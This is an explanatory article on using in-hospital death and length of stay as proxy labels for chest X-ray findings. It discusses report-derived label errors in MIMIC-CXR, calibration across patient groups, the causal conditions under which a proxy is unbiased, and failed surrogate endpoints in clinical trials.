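# In-Hospital Death and Length of Stay as Substitutes for Diagnostic Labels

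## What is a proxy label, and why use a hospital outcome as one?

A proxy label is a recorded quantity that researchers use in place of a medical fact that is missing from their data or badly measured there. A medical AI model that reads X-rays, for example, is trained on many images labeled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" and tested on other images labeled the same way. These labels are often wrong. Hospital administrative records are more reliable, and they contain two quantities that researchers can use in place of a diagnosis: in-hospital death, meaning death before discharge from the admission in question, and length of stay, the time from admission to discharge or death. Researchers often turn length of stay into a yes-or-no label with a cutoff such as 7 or 10 days.

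### From the image to the label

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a radiology report from a public collection of chest X-rays. The patient had a history of Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and came to a Boston hospital with a fever. Doctors ordered a chest X-ray to look for pneumonia. The radiologist saw clear lungs and an old bulge in the middle of the chest that fit the lymphoma. The report ends, "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia" (consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or cells instead of air). Software that processed the report still labeled the image as pneumonia, so a model trained on the collection is given the image as an example of pneumonia.

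Errors can also enter before any software is involved, starting with the radiologist's reading of the X-ray. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two consultant radiologists labeled 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge, England, without seeing the reports, and labeled the reports without seeing the images. The study measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the images, kappa was 0.67 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and only 0.15 for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). On the reports, it was 0.80 to 0.94. Reports are appealing partly because they are easy to label consistently, but two people can agree on what a report says even when it is wrong about the lung.

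Radiologists write reports for the doctor treating the patient, not for a future dataset, and they leave things out. After a senior radiologist settled disagreements over the Cambridge images, 794 findings were labelled positive on the images, but 469 of them (59 percent) were labelled negative in the reports. Of the 618 findings labelled positive in the reports, 245 (40 percent) were labelled negative on the images. People did all of this labelling by hand, so software did not cause the mismatch.

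Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, asked a radiologist to explain disagreements between report labels and image labels in 500 Stanford studies. Radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart on an intensive care film unless it has changed. Some findings appear in the detailed Findings section of a report but not in the Impression, the short summary, which was the only part the person labelling the report had seen. One radiologist wrote "decreased pulmonary edema" (fluid in the lungs) with the patient's earlier condition in mind, while the people who looked only at the new film saw no edema. In another case the report's author had missed an effusion. The edema example shows a weakness in the image labels as well as the report labels, since someone who reads an image without the patient's history may lack information needed for a good reading, so neither set of labels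 can be treated as the truth.

An automatic labeller is software that turns a radiologist's report into diagnostic labels. *CheXpert* (2019) introduced the one behind the lymphoma patient's label, along with a large Stanford collection of X-rays. The labeller searches the report for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled, uses rules about grammar to classify each mention as negative, uncertain or positive, and combines the mentions into one label per finding. A mention that matches no rule for negation or uncertainty counts as positive. The lymphoma patient was presumably labelled as having pneumonia by this default, because the rules missed that the "no" in front of "focal consolidation" also covers the end of the sentence.

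If the report doesn't mention a finding, the labeller leaves a blank, which developers usually treat as a no. The labeller marks "No Finding" as positive only when it detects no abnormality, so if it misses one, it can label a sick patient as healthy. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022), a radiologist checked 1,200 "No Finding" labels against the reports and found only about 64 percent correct.

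Developers must also choose how to treat uncertain cases. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) includes an example of a report in which infection "cannot be excluded", which the labeller marks as "pneumonia, uncertain". The database has 15,769 studies labelled positive for pneumonia and 17,789 labelled uncertain. Developers who count the uncertain studies as positive therefore get more than twice as many pneumonia cases from the same reports as those who count them as negative.

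Fytas and colleagues ranked a range of X-ray models twice, once against the image labels and once against the report labels. For pleural effusion, the two rankings nearly matched, with a rank correlation of about 0.96 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). For atelectasis, the correlation was about 0.21 among models trained on paired images and text and then further trained on diagnostic labels. Within that group, which model looks best for atelectasis depends mostly on which labels the tester uses.

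Better software will remove some of these errors. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, 2026) compared labels from GPT-5.4 with the existing labels of a public chest CT collection. Radiologists reviewed 97 of the cases where the two differed and agreed with GPT-5.4 in 72. But even software that read reports perfectly could recover only what the radiologist saw and chose to write down. Judging by the Cambridge numbers, much of the error appears to be in the reports themselves.

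### What the hospital recorded about the same patient

The lymphoma patient's X-ray comes from MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a family of databases that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston build from the hospital's data. MIMIC-IV contains patient records, MIMIC-CXR contains chest X-rays with their reports, and shared patient numbers link the two. MIMIC-IV covers 364,627 patients and 546,028 hospital admissions between 2008 and 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, *MIMIC-IV*, 2024).

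They also explain how to match an image to a stay. If a patient enters the hospital on January 1, 2105 and leaves on January 3, an X-ray dated January 2 belongs to that stay. (The year is fictitious. To protect patients, the database's makers shift all of a person's dates by one random amount, which keeps the intervals intact.)

Suppose those were the lymphoma patient's dates. According to the documentation of MIMIC's *admissions table*, the record would contain an admission time, a discharge time, an empty field for the time of death, and a flag with the value 0, meaning the patient survived to discharge. From these entries, a researcher can compute a stay of two days and assign "no" to two proxy labels, "died in hospital" and "stayed longer than 10 days", without interpreting any images or text.

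The X-rays come only from patients who went through the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, a narrower group than the records cover. Rafferty and Rajan describe them as intensive care data, which is too narrow. The distinction matters because intensive care patients die at a much higher rate than admitted patients overall. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, report in-hospital death in 2.1 percent of all admissions and 11.6 percent of intensive care stays, with average hospital stays of 4.5 and 11.0 days. A further 141,175 people in the current version of MIMIC-IV went to the emergency department but were never admitted, so they have neither outcome.

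In work on these databases, race means the category in the hospital's record, which is a rough one. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* reports that MIMIC-IV has a single field for race and ethnicity with 33 different entries, and reduces them to five groups by taking the first word of each. Staff fill in the field again at every admission, so one person can have several races on file. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) kept each patient's most frequent entry. Outside MIMIC, *Frequency of Discordant Documentation of Patient Race and Ethnicity* found that in a statewide registry, the recorded category differed between emergency visits for 1.7 percent of adults and 7.0 percent of children.

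### The vocabulary, with numbers

The examples in this table are invented. They concern 1,000 hospital patients with one chest X-ray each.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The condition or image abnormality one wants to know about, whether or not anyone recorded it correctly | 100 patients have pneumonia |
| Diagnostic label | The recorded answer to whether a patient or image shows the finding | The labeller marks 120 patients positive, 80 of them rightly |
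| Proxy label | A recorded quantity used in place of the finding | 70 patients die in hospital, 20 of whom had pneumonia |
| Base rate, or prevalence | The share of a group for whom a label is positive | 70 deaths among 1,000 patients is a base rate of 7 percent |
| Model score | The number, here from 0 to 1, that a model gives a patient; higher means a positive label is more likely | One patient scores 0.30 |
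| Decision threshold | The score above which the model's output leads to action | That patient gets a second reading if the threshold is 0.25, and none if it is 0.40 |
| Equal calibration across groups | Patients with the same score have the outcome equally often, whichever group they belong to | Of patients who score 0.30, 30 in 100 women and 30 in 100 men have the outcome |

The true positive rate is the share of patients with the condition whom a test flags. The labeller in the table flags 80 of the 100 patients with pneumonia, so its true positive rate is 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom the test flags. The labeller flags 40 of the 900 patients without pneumonia, or about 4 percent.

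Equal calibration means that $P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=g)$ is the same for every group $g$ at each score $s$, where $Y$ is the outcome, $S$ the score and $G$ the group. An appendix by Zhang and colleagues gives a stricter condition, under which this probability must also equal $s$. A model can meet the first condition but fail the stricter one. For example, if 40 in 100 women and 40 in 100 men who score 0.30 have the outcome, the score is too low by the same amount for both.

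Unequal calibration causes harm when a hospital applies one threshold to everyone. Suppose a score of 0.30 corresponds to a real risk of 30 percent in men and 45 percent in women. If the hospital acts only on scores above 0.30, women get no attention until their risk passes 45 percent.

### What outcomes offer and what they lack

The lymphoma patient's report illustrates why hospital outcomes are attractive as labels. Hospitals record them for almost every admission without relying on a radiologist's judgement, and patients care about them in a way they don't care about a label for "enlarged cardiomediastinum". Some entries are odd, though. Hospitals sometimes open a second account for an organ donor who has died, which appears in MIMIC as a separate admission with a very short or negative length of stay. The time of death also occasionally disagrees with the time of discharge because of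 a typing error. Researchers who know about such cases can look for them.

But a hospital outcome does not always match what the X-ray shows. A patient can die of a stroke with clear lungs, and most people with an abnormal chest X-ray go home. Zhang and colleagues give summary statistics for 42,877 X-rays from hospital stays. About 70 percent of the images lacked the label "No Finding", so they were abnormal according to the labeller. About 7 percent came from patients who died in hospital. Even if all of those images were abnormal, roughly nine in ten abnormal images would still have come from survivors. Length of stay fits better, but still loosely. About a third of the images came from stays longer than 10 days, so at least half of the abnormal ones came from shorter stays.

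An outcome label also applies to a whole admission, so it can't reflect findings that change from one image to the next. If a patient has eight X-rays over two weeks in hospital, with an effusion on the first but not on the last, all eight get the same outcome label.

### Training on an outcome, or testing with one

Length of stay is not a proxy when it is what a hospital wants to predict, for example to plan its beds. *Evaluating the Fairness of the MIMIC-IV Dataset and a Baseline Algorithm* (2024) describes a model that sorts intensive care stays into short and extended. On 9,156 test cases, it correctly identified 1,646 of the 2,656 extended stays, a true positive rate of 62 percent, and wrongly flagged 542 of the 6,500 short ones, a false positive rate of 8 percent.

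A hospital outcome becomes a proxy label when someone reads the model's score as a measure of how ill a patient is. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022), in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, object to models that predict readmission within 30 days because readmission reflects insurance, access and willingness to seek care as well as illness. Kulkarni and Visweswaran (2026), in *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, similarly note that hospitalization rates can make people who struggle to get care look healthier than they are. This problem is usually called label bias, which means that the relation between the label and the finding it stands for differs systematically between groups. The best-known case is the use of health costs as a stand-in for health needs. A model trained on such a label carries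 the difference into its scores.

Alternatively, the model learns from diagnostic labels, and the outcome is used only to test it afterwards. Zhang and colleagues did this with a model trained to predict "No Finding". They compared patients with the same score and checked whether some groups died, or stayed long, more often than others. A poor proxy cannot make the model worse here, because the model never trains on it, but it can mislead the people doing the test. If older patients with a given score stay longer than younger ones, the diagnostic labels may be missing disease in older patients, or older patients may simply wait longer for a place in a nursing home. Concluding that the labels are at fault requires assuming that the outcome is an unbiased proxy, meaning that among patients with the same true finding status it is equally frequent in every group.

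## What happened when hospital outcomes were used to test a chest X-ray model?

Zhang and colleagues used death and length of stay to check an X-ray model near the end of a paper that was mostly about making chest X-ray models fairer. Their models learned to predict "No Finding" from MIMIC-CXR images, and all of them did much worse on older patients. The team measured performance by AUROC, which here is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen clear X-ray a higher score than a randomly chosen abnormal one. They compared nine methods for narrowing such gaps between groups. None of the more complex methods worked better for the worst-off group than training on equal numbers of images from every group, and the methods that forced error rates to match did so by making the model worse for every group.

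The data could still have been the problem. The same software produced the training and test labels, so a fault in it could create a gap between groups or hide one.

### Checking the labels

The team already had two warnings about the "No Finding" label, both in the form of F1 scores. F1 combines two quantities. Precision ($P$) is the share of the labeller's "No Finding" reports that a radiologist would also call clear. Recall ($R$) is the share of truly clear reports that the labeller finds. The formula is

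$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

and the result sits close to the lower of the two. A labeller with 90 percent precision and 10 percent recall has an F1 of 18 percent, where a plain average would give 50.

*CheXpert* gives its labeller's F1 for "No Finding" as 76.9 percent on 1,000 Stanford reports, the lowest of its 14 categories. Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) tested the same labeller on 687 reports from Boston for *CheXbert*, and the score fell to 54.3 percent. "No Finding" is hard because a mistake about any other finding can make this label wrong. Some of the mistakes that Smit and colleagues list would make a sick patient look healthy, as when the labeller missed cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in a report that misspelled it as "cariomegaly". Others would make a healthy patient look sick, as when it labelled a heart "slightly larger but still within normal range" as cardiomegaly.

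Zhang and colleagues checked 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports and found that 64.1 percent of the "No Finding" labels were correct. They took about 200 reports for each combination of two sexes and three race groups (White, Black and "Other"). A radiologist on the team did the check and saw only the report text.

The 64.1 percent measures only precision. The radiologist read only reports labelled "No Finding", so the check could not find clear reports that the labeller had missed. With a precision of 64.1 percent, the earlier F1 score of 54.3 implies a recall of about 47 percent, which would mean that the labeller misses about half of the clear reports. This is a rough guess because the two figures come from different samples.

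Label accuracy did not differ significantly between men and women, between race groups, or between combinations of the two. It did differ by age, and was highest in patients aged 18 to 40 and lowest in those over 80. The models had also done worst on the oldest patients, and the team suggests that inaccurate labels may be one reason. They add that older patients often have several illnesses at once, which makes their reports harder for both software and radiologists to label.

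A simpler explanation for at least some of the age gap is that older people have fewer clear X-rays. For example, a labeller might, at every age, mark 90 of every 100 clear reports "No Finding" and wrongly do the same to 20 of every 100 abnormal ones. In a young group where 60 of 100 reports are clear, it would give the label to 54 clear reports and 8 abnormal ones, so 87 percent of its "No Finding" labels would be right. In an old group where 20 of 100 are clear, it would label 18 clear reports and 16 abnormal ones, and only 53 percent would be right. The real groups differ about this much: 63 percent of MIMIC-CXR images from patients aged 18 to 40 have the label, compared with 23 percent of those from patients over 80. So the labeller may be as accurate on old people's reports as on anyone's. Either way, the test of the model is less reliable, because more of the old patients labelled healthy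 are ill.

The age result also rests on few reports. The team balanced the 1,200 reports by sex and race but not by age. If the patients' ages were distributed as they are among all "No Finding" images, only about 90 of the reports were for patients over 80.

A radiologist who reads only the report can't catch what it leaves out, and later work suggests that reports leave out a lot. For *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026), experts looked at the images from 2,160 MIMIC-CXR studies. Of the 1,998 studies labelled "No Finding", 979 showed an enlarged heart. Across all 2,160 studies, the labels missed 1,066 enlarged hearts. In 55 of those cases the report explicitly ruled out an enlarged heart, and in the other 1,011 it didn't mention the heart's size as abnormal. These proportions may not hold for the whole collection, because more than nine in ten of these studies had the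 "No Finding" label, against about four in ten images overall. But given the omissions, 64.1 percent looks like an overestimate of how many "No Finding" patients have a clear X-ray.

### Building three proxies from the hospital record

Outcomes avoid these problems, since neither a radiologist nor a labeller produces them. To use them, Zhang and colleagues had to link each image to a hospital stay, which is possible for many images in MIMIC-CXR because of how the dataset was assembled. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*, first identified patients X-rayed in the emergency department, then collected all the chest X-rays those patients had at the hospital between 2011 and 2016. The collection therefore includes films from wards and intensive care as well as the emergency department.

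The fairness team joined the images to MIMIC-IV and kept the X-rays that patients had during a hospital stay, which left 42,877 images, or 11 percent of the full collection of 376,206. They don't specify whether they searched the whole collection or only the sixth set aside for testing, in which case they kept about two thirds. This restriction excludes emergency patients who went home. It may also exclude X-rays from the hours before a formal admission, if the team used the recorded admission time. The remaining images come from sicker people, and 30 percent of them have the "No Finding" label, compared with 40 percent in the full collection.

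For each image the team then answered three yes-or-no questions. They phrased them so that "yes" is the good outcome, to match "No Finding":

1. Did the patient leave the hospital alive?
2. Did the whole stay last at most 10 days?
3. Did the patient stay at most 7 more days after the X-ray?

Suppose a patient enters the hospital on the 1st of the month, has X-rays on the 2nd and the 9th, and goes home on the 13th. Both images get a "yes" on the first question, and a "no" on the second because the stay lasted 12 days. On the third question, the image from the 2nd gets a "no" (11 days before discharge) and the image from the 9th gets a "yes" (4 days before discharge). Only the third proxy can change during a stay, so it reflects a patient's recovery a little better.

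A patient who dies on the third day gets a "no" on the first question but a "yes" on the other two, because the stay was short. The team mentions no step to exclude such patients, so the stay proxies count them as healthy. The team also gives no reason for choosing 10 and 7 days, and it writes the cutoffs as "at most" in one place and "less than" in another, so it is unclear how a stay of exactly 10 days is classified.

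They expected all three proxies to correlate "positively and highly" with the "No Finding" label. That was optimistic, because many people with abnormal X-rays go home within a week.

### What the calibration curves showed

The test borrows its design from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), the study of health costs that made label bias widely known. That study examined an algorithm that scored patients by predicted cost, which health systems used to decide who needed extra help. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, judging by signs of uncontrolled illness. The gap arose because costs don't reliably reflect illness when access to care is unequal. According to the study, correcting the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5.

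Zhang and colleagues did the same with a model trained on "No Finding" without any of the fairness methods. For each group of patients, they plotted how often the outcome occurred at each score. If the curves coincide, the model is equally calibrated across the groups.

They first drew the curves for the "No Finding" label itself. The scores were too high everywhere, perhaps partly because the model had learned from a collection with a higher proportion of images without findings than this sicker subset, but the curves did not differ significantly between groups. On its own, this is weak evidence that the model treats groups alike, because the same software produced the labels for training and for grading. If the software missed disease more often in one group, the model could learn that error and the curves would still coincide.

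Hospital outcomes differed between some patient groups with the same model score. White and Black patients with the same score died in hospital about equally often, but patients in the "Other" group died more often than either and were less likely to have a short stay. At the same score, death rates differed somewhat by age, and the chance of a long stay differed significantly. The team reports no gap between men and women. They published the results as curves, without a table showing the size of the gaps.

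The gap for "Other" is hard to interpret because it's unclear who is in the group. The three race groups add up to 100 percent of the images, so patients with no recorded race are either in "Other" or missing from the data. If they are in "Other", the group may include people who were too ill on arrival to answer a question about race, and who would die more often whatever their X-rays looked like. The group also has fewer deaths than the image counts suggest. About 720 of its roughly 7,500 images come from patients who died, but one patient can have several images.

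This affects the error bars too. To estimate uncertainty, the team recalculated the curves on 250 random resamples of the data, and their description suggests that they drew images one at a time. All the images from one stay have the same in-hospital death label. If eight images from one patient who died are treated as independent, the error bars come out too narrow, and a gap can look significant when it isn't. Resampling whole patients would have avoided this.

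### Differences in care or differences in labels?

The team infers biased labels from these gaps by assuming that the proxies are unbiased at any given true probability of "No Finding". Without that assumption, the same curves could also come from biased proxies. The invented numbers below illustrate both explanations for people with the same model score. In the middle column, older patients are as healthy as younger ones but go home later. In the last column, they go home just as promptly, but the model has missed disease in many of them.

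| | Younger patients | Older patients, if care differs | Older patients, if labels are at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly clear X-rays, out of 100 | 60 | 60 | 35 |
| Clear patients who leave within 10 days | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Abnormal patients who leave within 10 days | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| All who leave within 10 days, out of 100 | 74 | 64 | 64 |

The scores and discharge dates alone give 74 and 64 in both cases. Matching curves don't show that the labels are unbiased either. If doctors missed more disease in one group but also sent that group home earlier, the two effects could cancel out.

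The health cost study had a stronger test, because it checked a poor label, cost, against signs of uncontrolled illness, which are much closer to what a doctor wants to know. The X-ray study used in-hospital death and length of stay, which are further from the diagnosis than the label is, since many deaths and long stays have nothing to do with the chest. The "No Finding" label may be wrong a third of the time, but it does at least describe the chest.

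The team's figures also show that the assumption cannot hold across age groups for both death and length of stay. Patients over 80 died in hospital more often than patients aged 60 to 80, yet a larger share of them had short stays. If a clear X-ray made both survival and a short stay more likely, to the same degree at every age, the death rates would imply that clear X-rays were less common among the over-80s than in the younger group, while the lengths of stay would imply that they were more common. At least one of the two outcomes must therefore depend on age in some way unrelated to the X-ray. Quick deaths, which count as short stays, may account for part of the conflict.

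Zhang and colleagues write that they can't tell whether the differences in length of stay come from the way hospitals care for people of different ages or from errors in the "No Finding" label. Yet in the next sentence they present their results as a demonstration that biased training labels "may lead to disparities in group calibration" once hospitals use the model. The "may" makes this claim hard to contradict, but the evidence shows only that calibration curves that coincide when measured against the label can separate when measured against an outcome. It doesn't show whether biased training labels caused the separation.

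The label check gives some independent support to the idea that label errors caused the age gap, since the labels were least accurate in the oldest patients. This isn't conclusive, because the same pattern would appear even if the labeller made the same kinds of errors at every age. The check gives no such support for the gap affecting "Other" patients, because it found no significant difference in label accuracy between race groups. If label errors caused that gap, they must be errors that reading the reports can't reveal.

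A direct test would have radiologists read X-rays from older and younger patients with the same score, without knowing the patients' ages, and count the clear X-rays in each group. If the counts match, the gap in outcomes comes from something other than the labels. This would take radiologists' time, which the proxies were supposed to save, but a few hundred images might be enough.

The team never trained a model to predict in-hospital death or length of stay, and the model they tested did much worse on these outcomes than on its own labels. They found this unsurprising, since the model had not learned to predict the outcomes. But the result could equally mean that a chest X-ray contains little information about them, in which case training would not help much. Training a second model on the same images to predict the outcomes would have shown which explanation is closer to the truth.

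## When can an outcome stand in for a finding?

The calibration test on the X-ray model relied on the assumption that death and length of stay are unbiased proxies. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024) state that assumption precisely and work out what a researcher can conclude when it holds. Pfohl also co-wrote the X-ray study, which the 2024 paper cites as an example of this kind of test.

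### The condition

The paper uses causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the simplest case, the finding causes the outcome, as when pneumonia raises a patient's chance of death. For death to be an unbiased proxy, men and women with pneumonia must die at the same rate, and men and women without pneumonia must also die at the same rate. Men may still die more often overall if pneumonia is more common among them, but the condition rules out any other sex difference in death rates.

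*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) discusses a proxy that fails this condition. Judges want to know whether a defendant is likely to commit another crime, but the models they consult predict whether the police will arrest the defendant again. Arrests follow from crimes, but if the police patrol one neighborhood more heavily, two people who commit the same offense face different chances of arrest depending on where they live.

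In symbols, let $Y$ be the finding, $O$ the recorded outcome and $G$ the group. The condition is

$$O \perp G \mid Y$$

which reads "$O$ is independent of $G$, given $Y$". For a yes-or-no finding it comes down to two equalities. $P(O=1 \mid Y=1, G=g)$ must be the same for every group $g$, and so must $P(O=1 \mid Y=0, G=g)$. A proxy can meet one and fail the other, for example if a disease is equally deadly in everyone but older patients die more often of other things.

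Sometimes the proxy comes before the finding. Suppose a researcher wants to know who has a broken bone, and the records show only who has had a fall. Falls cause fractures, so the arrow now runs from the proxy to the finding, and the condition flips:

$$Y \perp G \mid O$$

A record of falls is an unbiased proxy for fractures only if people who fell break bones equally often in every group, and people who didn't fall do too. Older people's bones break more easily, so the proxy is biased when the groups are age groups. Mhasawade and colleagues call proxies that precede the finding "surrogate proxies", after a practice in clinical trials.

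Death always comes after a finding, but part of a hospital stay can come before it. Pneumonia lengthens a stay, and a long stay gives a patient time to catch pneumonia in the hospital, so an X-ray from day 12 may show pneumonia that the patient caught during the first 11 days. Neither condition covers an outcome that is both a cause and an effect of the finding. One of Zhang and colleagues' proxies counts only the days after the X-ray, which removes most of this problem.

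### One death rate, several explanations

Nobody can check the condition by looking at outcomes alone. Suppose 30 percent of patients in group A have some finding. Of those who have it, 15 percent die in hospital, and of those who don't, 3 percent die. The death rate in group A is then

$$0.30 \times 0.15 + 0.70 \times 0.03 = 0.066$$

or 6.6 percent. In group B it is 5.4 percent. One explanation is that fewer people in group B have the finding, and that it is just as dangerous for them:

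$$0.20 \times 0.15 + 0.80 \times 0.03 = 0.054$$

Another is that the finding is exactly as common as in group A, but that those who have it die less often in hospital, at 11 percent:

$$0.30 \times 0.11 + 0.70 \times 0.03 = 0.054$$

In the first case, death is an unbiased proxy and correctly reflects a difference in disease. In the second, it is biased, and the groups are equally ill. Group B could even have more disease, since its death rate would also be 5.4 percent if 40 percent of patients had the finding and a 9 percent risk of death, and the rest had a 3 percent risk. The death rate gives only one equation for three unknowns (how common the finding is, and the death risk with and without it). More patients would make the 5.4 percent estimate more precise but would not help choose between the explanations.

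Equal death rates wouldn't show that disease rates are equal either, because a difference in disease and a difference in death risk can cancel out. Comparing patients with the same model score doesn't solve this problem, as the X-ray study showed. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues face the same problem in deciding which inputs a risk model should use, because the answer depends on how the proxy relates to the true outcome, which researchers rarely observe.

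### What calibration against an outcome implies

If a researcher assumes that a proxy is unbiased, calibration curves become informative. Fairness researchers call equal calibration across groups "sufficiency". According to *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026), if a model meets this condition, relabeling its scores is enough to make each one match the real risk.

Take an unbiased proxy that follows from the finding. Let $d_1$ be the chance of the outcome with the finding and $d_0$ the chance without it. Among patients in group $g$ with score $s$,

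$$P(O=1 \mid s, g) = d_0 + (d_1 - d_0)\,P(Y=1 \mid s, g)$$

Because the proxy is unbiased, $d_0$ and $d_1$ are the same in every group. So if the groups differ on the left side, they must differ in the last term on the right, which is how often patients with that score have the finding. Unequal calibration against the proxy therefore implies unequal calibration against the finding.

The formula also shows how much a difference in the prevalence of a finding changes the death rate. When the risk of death is 15 percent with the finding and 3 percent without it, $d_1 - d_0$ is 12 percentage points. If 30 percent of one group and 20 percent of another have the finding at the same score, their death rates are 6.6 and 5.4 percent. The 10-point difference in prevalence produces a 1.2-point difference in death rates.

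If two groups with the same score die equally often, they may be equally ill, or the outcome may be too weakly related to the finding to reveal a difference. If $d_1 = d_0$, the outcome carries no information about the finding, and the curves coincide whatever the model does. For a yes-or-no finding, any difference between $d_1$ and $d_0$ is enough in principle, but a small one takes many patients to detect. An 80 percent chance of detecting the gap between 6.6 and 5.4 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level requires about 6,100 patients per group at that score. If a radiologist could read the finding directly, about 290 per group would be enough.

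For a proxy that comes before the finding, the safe and unsafe inferences trade places. If a model is equally calibrated for falls, and falls break bones equally often in every group, it must be equally calibrated for fractures. If it is unequally calibrated for falls, it is probably unequal for fractures too, but that takes an extra assumption. The paper sets out all four cases:

| Proxy | Holds without further assumptions | Holds only with further assumptions |
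|---|---|---|
| Follows the finding, unbiased | Unequal calibration on the proxy implies unequal calibration on the finding | Equal on the proxy implies equal on the finding |
| Follows the finding, biased | Nothing | Equal on the proxy implies unequal on the finding |
| Precedes the finding, unbiased | Equal on the proxy implies equal on the finding | Unequal on the proxy implies unequal on the finding |
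| Precedes the finding, biased | Nothing | Equal on the proxy implies unequal on the finding |

In the rows for biased proxies, good calibration against the proxy is a bad sign, because the same score then corresponds to different chances of the finding in each group. Suppose the finding carries an 11 percent death risk in group B, as in the earlier version, and a model is perfectly calibrated for death in both groups. Among patients with a predicted risk of 9 percent, half of those in group A have the finding, since $0.03 + 0.12 \times 0.50 = 0.09$, and three quarters of those in group B do, since $0.03 + 0.08 \times 0.75 = 0.09$. If a hospital used a single threshold on this score to look for the finding, group B patients would need a higher chance of having it to be flagged. Unequal calibration against a biased proxy isn't reassuring either, because the model may also be unequally calibrated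 against the finding.

Even in the middle column, the formula needs $d_0$ and $d_1$ to stay the same at every score, which means that nothing in the patient's data may affect the outcome except through the finding. Mhasawade and colleagues build this assumption into all their diagrams, but chest X-rays can easily violate it. A model that scores images for pneumonia may also react to an enlarged heart, which affects survival whether or not the patient has pneumonia. If one group has more enlarged hearts at a given score, it will have more deaths at that score even when pneumonia is equally common. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) groups their method with others that depend on structural assumptions of this kind. For hospital outcomes, this assumption is at least as hard to defend as the condition on groups.

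### The simulation

Mhasawade and colleagues also tested the table on invented data, where they could decide which proxies were biased. They generated 10,000 cases, each with a group (0 or 1, equally likely), one numerical feature and a true yes-or-no finding. A higher value of the feature made the finding more likely in group 0 and less likely in group 1. They then derived three proxies from the finding. One was fairly clean, one was noisy, and one was biased because group membership affected it directly. The equations imply these rates:

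| Share of cases with a positive proxy | Group 0, no finding | Group 0, finding | Group 1, no finding | Group 1, finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean proxy | 50% | 72% | 50% | 72% |
| Noisy proxy | 50% | 55% | 50% | 55% |
| Biased proxy | 50% | 82% | 90% | 98% |

They trained separate models to predict the finding and each proxy on half the cases, using gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Each model took the feature and the group as inputs. They used the other half to draw calibration curves for each group.

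The model trained on the biased proxy was equally calibrated across groups when tested on that proxy, but not when tested against the true finding. Both unbiased proxies also showed this difference between groups. The gap was larger on the clean proxy than on the noisy one, as the formula predicts. The finding changes the clean proxy by 22 points and the noisy one by about 5, so any gap should be about a fifth as large on the noisy proxy.

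The model trained on the true finding was equally calibrated against the clean and noisy proxies, but not against the biased one. Someone who trusted the biased proxy would therefore have rejected this model and approved the one trained on the biased label.

In three further simulations, one proxy came before the finding and one came after it. When only one proxy was biased, a model trained on the other was equally calibrated against the finding. When both were biased, a model trained on either was not, and a model trained on the finding itself appeared unequally calibrated against both proxies. The authors say their approach needs at least one proxy known to be unbiased, and they leave open how to identify a biased proxy without one. They found a similar pattern when they reanalyzed synthetic data based on the health cost study.

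The simulations confirm the reasoning under ideal conditions, where the authors wrote the equations and knew which proxies were sound. They don't show that any hospital outcome resembles the clean proxy. The tests were also easier than they would be with hospital data because at least half the cases were positive for every proxy, whereas in-hospital death is rare.

### Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials

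Medical researchers have argued about such substitutes for decades. Trials that measure deaths or strokes take years, so researchers often measure something quicker, such as blood pressure or tumor size. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite estimates that 20 to 78 percent of trials use such a surrogate endpoint as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition.

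The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test for surrogates in 1989. *Informed decision‐making* summarizes it as the requirement that a surrogate should capture all of the dependence of the true endpoint on the treatment. Once a patient's surrogate measurements are known, the treatment the patient received should give no further information about the risk of the true endpoint. With group in place of treatment, this is the condition for a proxy that precedes the finding, $Y \perp G \mid O$.

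One famous surrogate that failed was the suppression of irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Patients with these heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them drugs to suppress the irregular beats. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) reports that more than a quarter of a million Americans a year received encainide or flecainide, two of these drugs. A trial then assigned 1,498 patients to one of the two drugs or a placebo, and the researchers stopped it after an average of ten months. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* puts the risk of death on the drugs at 2.5 times the risk on placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats but increased deaths by some other route.

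A surrogate can also miss a real benefit. Fleming and Powers describe a trial of interferon in children with chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder. The drug cut the rate of recurrent serious infections by 70 percent but had no detectable effect on how well the patients' cells killed bacteria in laboratory tests. The investigators had seriously considered using those tests as the main outcome, which would have hidden the drug's benefit.

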